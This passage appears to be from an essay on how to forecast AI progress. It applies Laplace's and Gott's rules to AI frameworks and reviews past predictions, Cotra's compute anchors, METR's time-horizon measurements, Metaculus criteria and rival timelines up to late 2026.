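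A commenter on an online AI-risk forum applied the induction to arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. He pointed out that ten years earlier, hardly anyone would have predicted deep learning in enough detail to help make it safe. Researchers had tried to get round their ignorance by making assumptions that should hold for any design. They assumed that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function and that its first priority would be to increase its own intelligence. Many had since rejected both assumptions or stopped treating them as a good basis for research. The commenter concluded that we should be suspicious of any argument in which someone admits that we don't know what AI will look like, then states what we can at least assume.

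This is a local induction of the sort that Ruhmkorff recommends, since it covers one field and one kind of assumption. But it rests on only two cases, which the commenter chose because they had gone badly. Another participant replied that the discarded ideas may have been necessary steps, since researchers perhaps had to work with utility functions before they could see what was wrong with them. A third argued that if nobody can tell in advance which safety research will be useful, the danger is greater. That seems correct, because the induction weakens particular stories about why AI will go well as much as those about how it could go wrong.

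Some people would like to turn the record into a number. Laplace supplied a rule for this as well. If something has happened in s cases out of n, and we know nothing else, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule treats every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, then averages over the rates in light of the cases. When all five of five cases went one way, the average is

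∫p⁶ dp / ∫p⁵ dp = (1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Cybernetics, symbolic search, expert systems, perceptrons, and learning from hand-chosen features each once had a large following in AI, but researchers no longer work mainly from any of them. With all five frameworks superseded, the rule gives a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent, that the next will be too. This happens to match Laudan's ratio of six to one.

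But we can also count the claims that these frameworks and their critics made:

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A system can correct itself by feedback from its errors | Kept |
| Rules of thumb can guide a search for solutions | Kept |
| A network can learn by adjusting the strength of its connections | Kept |
| Experts can state most of what they know as rules | Given up |
| People must choose the features that a program learns from | Given up |
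| A network with more parameters than examples will predict badly | Given up |

Three out of six gives (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or exactly 1/2. The probability has fallen from 86 to 50 per cent only because we divided the same history differently. Someone else could choose six other claims and get another answer. Even if everyone accepted these six, they would be too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. By the same reasoning that produces the rule, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate lies between 23 and 77 per cent.

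The first count also has a flaw that more examples would not fix. We call a framework "past" only if people have stopped working from it, so any list of past frameworks will show a failure rate of 100 per cent. Adding deep learning as a framework that has survived so far changes the count to five out of six, and the rule then gives 6/8, or 75 per cent. That figure isn't quite right either, because deep learning may still be superseded. These numbers also don't show when a framework will be superseded, so even 86 per cent is compatible with deep learning lasting another century.

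### How long deep learning may last

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its age alone. He thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he was seeing the Wall at a random moment in its existence, there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing it in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of its life would be over and three times its present age would remain, while at the end, three quarters would be over and a third of its present age would remain. So there was a 50 per cent chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

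If we date deep learning from the ImageNet competition of 2012, it is 14 years old in 2026. Gott's rule then gives it a 50 per cent chance of lasting between about 5 and 42 more years, and a 95 per cent chance of lasting between about four months and 546 years more.

The rule depends on our applying it at a random moment in a framework's life. Suppose expert systems dominated AI from 1968 to 1988, roughly as in Dhar's chronology. The rule would have given a correct range if applied between 1973 and 1983, too short a range before that, and too long a range afterwards. It is right half the time by construction, but we can't tell from it which half we are in. And people ask how long a framework will last when it has just done something remarkable or seems to be in trouble, not at random moments. In 2026 they have been asking because language models have done remarkable things, and it isn't obvious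 whether that happens more often early or late in a framework's life.

The starting date also matters as much as the choice of cases did for Laplace's rule:

| What counts as the framework | Starting date | Age in 2026 | 50 per cent range for further life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained by backpropagation | 1986 | 40 years | 13 to 120 years |
| Deep networks as the dominant tool | 2012 | 14 years | 5 to 42 years |
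| Transformers | 2017 | 9 years | 3 to 27 years |
| Models trained to reason at length | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months to 6 years |

In Dhar's own scheme, deep learning has already given way to general models pre-trained on broad data, so its further life is zero.

If frameworks are superseded because researchers find their limits, it may also make more sense to measure their age by the amount of research done on them than by years. Suppose that research on deep learning has doubled every four years since 2012 and will continue to. Gott's reasoning then gives a 50 per cent chance that the research still to come before deep learning is superseded will be between a third of and three times the amount already done. At that rate of growth, that much research would take between one and a half and eight years. Growth in research makes the expected end come sooner in this calculation, whereas Fahrbach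 used the growth of science to argue that present theories are secure, because so much recent work has not overturned them.

Gott's rule is useful mainly as a check on overconfidence. Anyone sure that deep learning will be gone in two years, or that it will last two centuries, needs evidence beyond its age. There is a great deal of such evidence, and neither rule uses it. *Understanding scientific progress* calls the record of past failures higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how far to trust the ordinary evidence for a theory. It matters most when ordinary evidence is thin, so a developer who can train a larger network and measure whether it improves doesn't need to consider what happened to cybernetics.

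### Which claims last

It is more useful to ask which kinds of claim within frameworks have lasted, because whole frameworks are hard to count. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré took this approach in 1900, when Parisian intellectuals were declaring science bankrupt because its theories kept collapsing. His best example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced this with electromagnetic fields, but the equations did not change. Poincaré concluded that science can discover how things are related but not what they are.

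The cases from AI and the study of the brain suggest something similar, with some important exceptions.

| Kind of claim | A claim that lasted | A claim that failed | How such claims usually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A single unit can't compute exclusive-or | None, if the proof is correct | People apply it to cases that it doesn't cover |
| Measured regularity | Loss falls smoothly as language models grow | The best model size grows as computation to the power of 0.73 | The measurements were faulty or the conditions change |
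| Mechanism | Sodium and potassium currents carry the nerve signal | A fluid inflates the muscle | Someone examines the parts |
| Claim about what intelligence is | People are still arguing about the candidates | Whatever beats everyone at chess is generally intelligent | A machine does the task in an unexpected way |

Theorems are the most durable part of a framework, but they are seldom the part people care about. Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons are still correct, but their guess about networks with more layers was wrong. The bias-variance equation also still holds, although people drew wrong conclusions from it, and if Thornley is right, the same is true of the theorems about coherent preferences. So it makes sense to check whether a system meets a theorem's conditions before checking whether the theorem is true.

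Measured regularities deserve a good deal of trust within the measured range, if more than one group has measured them. A single impressive study can turn out to be wrong or exaggerated, as Ioannidis found for 41 per cent of the highly cited clinical studies that were later retested. Scaling laws have kept their general shape, but some of their numbers have changed. A fitted curve also can't show that the trend will continue beyond the data, which is usually what people want to know.

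Poincaré's contemporary Ludwig Boltzmann thought that some mechanisms would last too, and he was right about atoms. Many physicists had regarded atoms as a convenient fiction until Jean Perrin measured their size and weight in several ways and the results agreed. The currents that Hodgkin and Huxley measured separately have lasted for the same reason, while the hydraulic model of the nerve had no such support. A mechanism confirmed by several independent methods may well outlast a curve fitted to one set of experiments. We know exactly how training changes a network, but by this standard, accounts of what a large network has learned, such as the idea that it simulates characters, are still at an early stage.

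Claims about what intelligence is have the worst record. They are usually based on the best example available at the time, and a new machine can have one trait without another that had always accompanied it in people. Some survive only because their defenders weaken them until almost nothing could count against them, as happened to the symbol hypothesis. A claim's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it is true, unless the claim has continued to rule something out.

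Most arguments about AI depend on several kinds of claim all being true. Suppose one depends on a proved theorem, a measured trend with a 90 per cent chance of continuing, and a claim about the nature of intelligence with a 50 per cent chance of being true. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 45 per cent, and checking the proof again would not raise it.

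## What changes of model do to forecasts

Laplace's and Gott's rules need only a framework's record or its age. Most people who forecast AI also rely on a conceptual model. They use it to choose a quantity to follow, to identify the mechanism they assume will keep it moving, and to decide whether the forecast came true. Someone who believed in expert systems in 1985 might have followed the number of rules in Cyc, assumed that every new rule brought it nearer to common sense, and planned to declare success once it could learn by reading. The number of rules did climb for decades, but even an accurate forecast of it could have misled anyone who wanted to know when machines would have common sense.

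### The predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) began as a speech that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers on 14 November 1957. It contains four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | By November 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Missed | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but a person had stated it |
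| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Depends on the critics | In the 1990s some listeners took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Missed | Psychologists adopted the language of information processing, mostly without writing programs |

Whether the prediction about music came true depends on the rule for judging it. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech, including Simon's remark that a computer in Illinois was already composing music, which a "competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting. If one judge is enough, the prediction had more or less come true before Simon made it, but it had probably failed by 1967 if most critics have to agree.

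Simon and Newell also had a mechanism in mind. They distinguished well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. Their program found proofs in logic using rules of thumb, as people do, and they expected the same approach to extend to ill-structured problems. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

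The forecast about chess was right that search would work but wrong by thirty years about when. Computers can now draft a policy on sick leave too, but they learned to do it from vast amounts of text, not by the mechanism that was forecast. A forecaster can therefore be right about what machines will eventually do but wrong about how or when.

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the speech in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), offering would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism" that told them never to make negative predictions. The joke has a serious basis, since one successful machine refutes the claim that no machine will ever do something, while an optimist whose date has passed can always name a later one. The British mathematician I. J. Good did this openly. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems around 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent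 machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### What studies of past forecasts found

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this claim on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year and calculated how many years ahead it was. Of the 62 predictions that they classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. The data didn't support the suspicion that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasters had named a date within five years of their own expected death.

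Their most striking conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this rested on a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the data had no column for who was an expert. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or a philosophical argument. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. In his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Sotala, 2016), one of the two researchers accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because they had published their data. Stuart Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

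| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. Researchers working on general intelligence may know something that others don't, or they may have chosen the subject because they already expected quick success. The table can't show which explanation is right or which group was more accurate.

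Muehlhauser (2016) raised another doubt about the sample. About 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts he examined came from the first AI scientists, a group of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. The habit of predicting AI in twenty years may therefore reflect a few social circles rather than the field as a whole.

Muehlhauser also read histories of AI and tracked down the original wording of famous predictions. He found that many quotations were less reliable or less extreme than their reputation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do,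 but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical environments and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concluded that the early optimism was real, and strongest from 1956 to about 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. In his reading, the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems and had little to do with human-level AI.

In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent answered within 20 years, 32 per cent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. The middle respondent therefore expected such computers by 2022. That forecast was at most a few years off if Chen and his co-authors were right to say in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI still falls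 short because it lacks long-term memory, the forecast was wrong and its error is still growing.

### Forecasting from the brain's computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. The quantity she followed was the computing power needed to train such a system, which she estimated from "biological anchors":

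1. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second.
2. A person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up, so a brain performs about 10^24 operations on the way to adulthood.
3. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution together performed perhaps 10^41.
4. Training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020 would probably take an amount between these. It depends heavily on how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which could be a second or several years.
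5. Trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and companies' budgets then give the year in which a developer could afford each amount.

Cotra's median was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so her forecast depended heavily on how she weighted them. One childhood's worth of computation has proved too little, as she had thought likely. The base model of DeepSeek's R1 used more than three times as much and did not transform the economy. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of promoting badly wrong timelines at the expense of saner views. Cotra moved her median by ten years in two years, which suggests that her first estimate was fragile. But she had published her assumptions step by step, so critics could see which ones to attack.

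Armstrong and Sotala described the main danger of this method in 2012. They distinguished "grind", which takes only work and money, from insight. People forecast grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to forecast an insight. Someone who infers the date of AI from the price of computing treats it as grind, and so must show that no new insight is necessary. Cotra assumed existing methods would be enough if developers could afford to scale them up. The success of larger models has made this more plausible, though training computation remains an imperfect guide to what a system can do.

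### Forecasting from the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, chose to measure performance directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do many of the tasks, then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. In its simplest form this is

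p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has an 80 per cent chance on tasks of half an hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

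The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170 and gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. From that, we can calculate when each trend would reach 167 hours, about a month of work.

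| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | × 3.6 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | × 6.9 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 | February 2027 |

These dates depend more on the growth rate than on the exact starting horizon. Halving it delays each date by one doubling time, between three and six and a half months, while the choice of trend moves the date by seventeen months. The new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

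*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the results depend on METR's methods by accounting for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

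Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond that difficulty rises steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. In METR's figures, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour early the next year. Some of the speed-up since 2024 may have come from models passing through the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

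### When the measure runs out

A larger difficulty is that METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the test would barely distinguish the two. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and could double the 80 per cent horizons.

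Cotra, by then at METR, had this problem with her own forecasts. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

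She also doubted whether a time horizon would still mean much at that length. One person has to debug a program from start to finish, because each step depends on the last. But a team can divide a year-long project into parts, much as a test of a hundred sums is a hundred tiny tasks. If AI systems can do the parts and keep good records, they may not need a one-year horizon to complete a year-long project. Dividing up a project well is difficult, though, and people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project. One of her colleagues suggested instead measuring how long a large team would take.

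In November METR released a new set of measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) had found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research.

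The energy investor and writer Ramez Naam thinks that such charts mislead people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam), he cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data are good evidence about the work people care about, but they cover one company over four months, and the result also depends on which tasks staff choose to give the AI. METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, are easier to compare over time but less like a job.

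### A criterion with four clauses

Muehlhauser later tried to score old forecasts systematically. His main finding, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, was that it is hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with a probability. Forecasting sites avoid this by writing the rule for judging before anyone answers. Metaculus, where members of the public give probabilities and the site combines them, has a well-known question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. One system must do all of the following:

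| Clause | How a capable system could still miss it |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | The contest has not taken place since 2019, so somebody has to decide which test is equivalent |
| Score at least 90 per cent on sentences in which the reader must work out what a word refers to | A system trained specially for this test can pass it, but the same system must satisfy the other clauses |
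| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training | A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten |
| Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | No company may bother to try |

The question also requires the system to be unified rather than a bundle of separate programs, so that it can, for example, explain its answers or describe what is happening in the game.

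The clauses reflect what people in 2020 thought was difficult for AI. GPT-4.5 comfortably passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, but a stricter judge could require a longer one. The limit on practice exams was a sensible way to exclude memorisation, but it could disqualify a model that solves much harder problems than any on the SAT. A system might therefore fail one of the four clauses even though it can do most of an accountant's job, and a system that meets them all might still be unable to remember what it learned last week.

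Precise clauses let forecasters compare their predictions with what happened, which nobody can do for the prediction about music. But a forecaster may then be predicting how the judges will read a clause, or whether a company will run an old video game. People who quote the resulting date as the arrival of general AI usually don't mention this.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasts about AI in the 1960s were too optimistic, and some forecasters may still have been making that mistake around 2020. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions about AI that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

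Forecasters soon began to underestimate progress instead. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best program then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022. That month Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3 per cent by writing out its reasoning and taking the most common of many answers. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025. They also underestimated scores on a broad test of knowledge, predicting 57 per cent when the result was 67.5. But they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the program.

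Planned Obsolescence reports that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, put it at 2.3 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

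Adding ten years to every forecast to correct for the optimism of 1957 would have made most forecasts from 2021 worse. The recent errors mostly concern benchmarks, where AI improves fastest, so they are weaker evidence that experts underestimate how soon AI will change medicine or office work.

### Combining a model with its rivals

A forecaster who isn't sure of her model can include the doubt in her answer. Suppose she thinks a machine has a 70 per cent chance of doing some job by 2035 if her present model is right, and a 30 per cent chance if one of the alternatives is. If she gives her own model an 80 per cent chance of being right, her forecast is

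0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

or 62 per cent. For every ten points of trust she loses, the forecast falls by four. Even if she gave up her model completely, it would fall only to 30 per cent.

New evidence changes the weights. If she observes something three times as likely under the alternatives as under her model, the odds in favour of her model fall from 4:1 to 4:3. Her trust in it drops to 57 per cent and her forecast to about 53 per cent.

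Doubt about a model affects dates differently. Suppose her model spreads probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2037, while the alternatives spread it over the following forty years.

| | Her model alone | With 80% trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance by | 2032 | 2033 |
| 90% chance by | 2036 | 2057 |

Her median moves by about a year, but the date by which she can be fairly confident moves by two decades. The doubt makes little difference to someone who plans only for the median, but a government should consider it when deciding how long to keep a safety programme running.

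The 30 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation because it has to cover every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, which Kyle Stanford warned about. She also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. If she reached 70 per cent by lowering an initial 80 to allow for possible errors in her model, the first term already includes some of the doubt that the second is meant to cover.

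### Trends and mechanisms

People who extrapolate trends can fairly reply to much of this that a trend can outlast the model that explains it. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades while engineers repeatedly changed the materials and design of chips. Armstrong and Sotala report that when it was tested by imagining different versions of history, it seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

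The time horizon similarly kept doubling when developers turned from larger training runs to reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. In another 2016 study, Muehlhauser gives a reason to expect this. Customers pay for what a machine can do and seldom care how, so when one method stops producing gains, funding moves to another. Capabilities are therefore probably easier to forecast than technical solutions.

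A forecaster needs some idea of the mechanism behind trends to know which will continue. Until the early 2000s, the clock speed of processors rose along with the number of transistors. Then clock speed nearly stopped rising, because faster chips got too hot, while the number of transistors kept growing. A forecaster in 2000 needed to know something about heat to tell which of the two would level off.

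Forecasts of pace also depend on the mechanism assumed. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that the trend sped up but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning could grow very fast only while it was a small part of the computing budget. The argument is sensible and may yet prove right about time horizons. In November 2026, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that another mechanism had already taken over. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

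This surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If METR is right, though, both the old trend and the argument for a slowdown would have led to forecasts that were too cautious.

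### The AI Futures Project and the expert panel

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI becomes better than any human programmer in early 2027, speeds up the company's research, and leads to AI far beyond human ability around the end of that year. The group presented the scenario as plausible, and several members thought somewhat later dates were more likely. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group assumed that time horizons double every four to four and a half months.

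*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster's year was 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall expectation is later than 2050.

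| | AI Futures Project | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| What they forecast | AI that can take over coding, then AI research | AI better than nine professionals in ten, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Main mechanism | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Each panelist uses her own |
| How to judge the result | Whether AI can do the work | Whether most panelists agree that AGI exists |

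Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could automate coding years before it outperformed nearly every judge, therapist and diplomat, and most of the panel might take even longer to agree that it had. But the definitions can hardly explain a difference of twenty years, because in the AI Futures scenario the automated researchers soon learn to do everything else. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI's help with research will keep compounding or will be limited by work it can't speed up, such as slow experiments and decisions that require judgment.

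METR's findings at Anthropic support the AI Futures Project on the early part of that process, and Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. OpenAI's data on real tasks and the models' poor designs for new tests support those who expect a bottleneck. The AI Futures Project also made the forecast that could be proved wrong sooner. If AI companies still rely on people to choose their research directions in 2030, its forecast will look badly mistaken, while the panel's median date will still be twenty years away.
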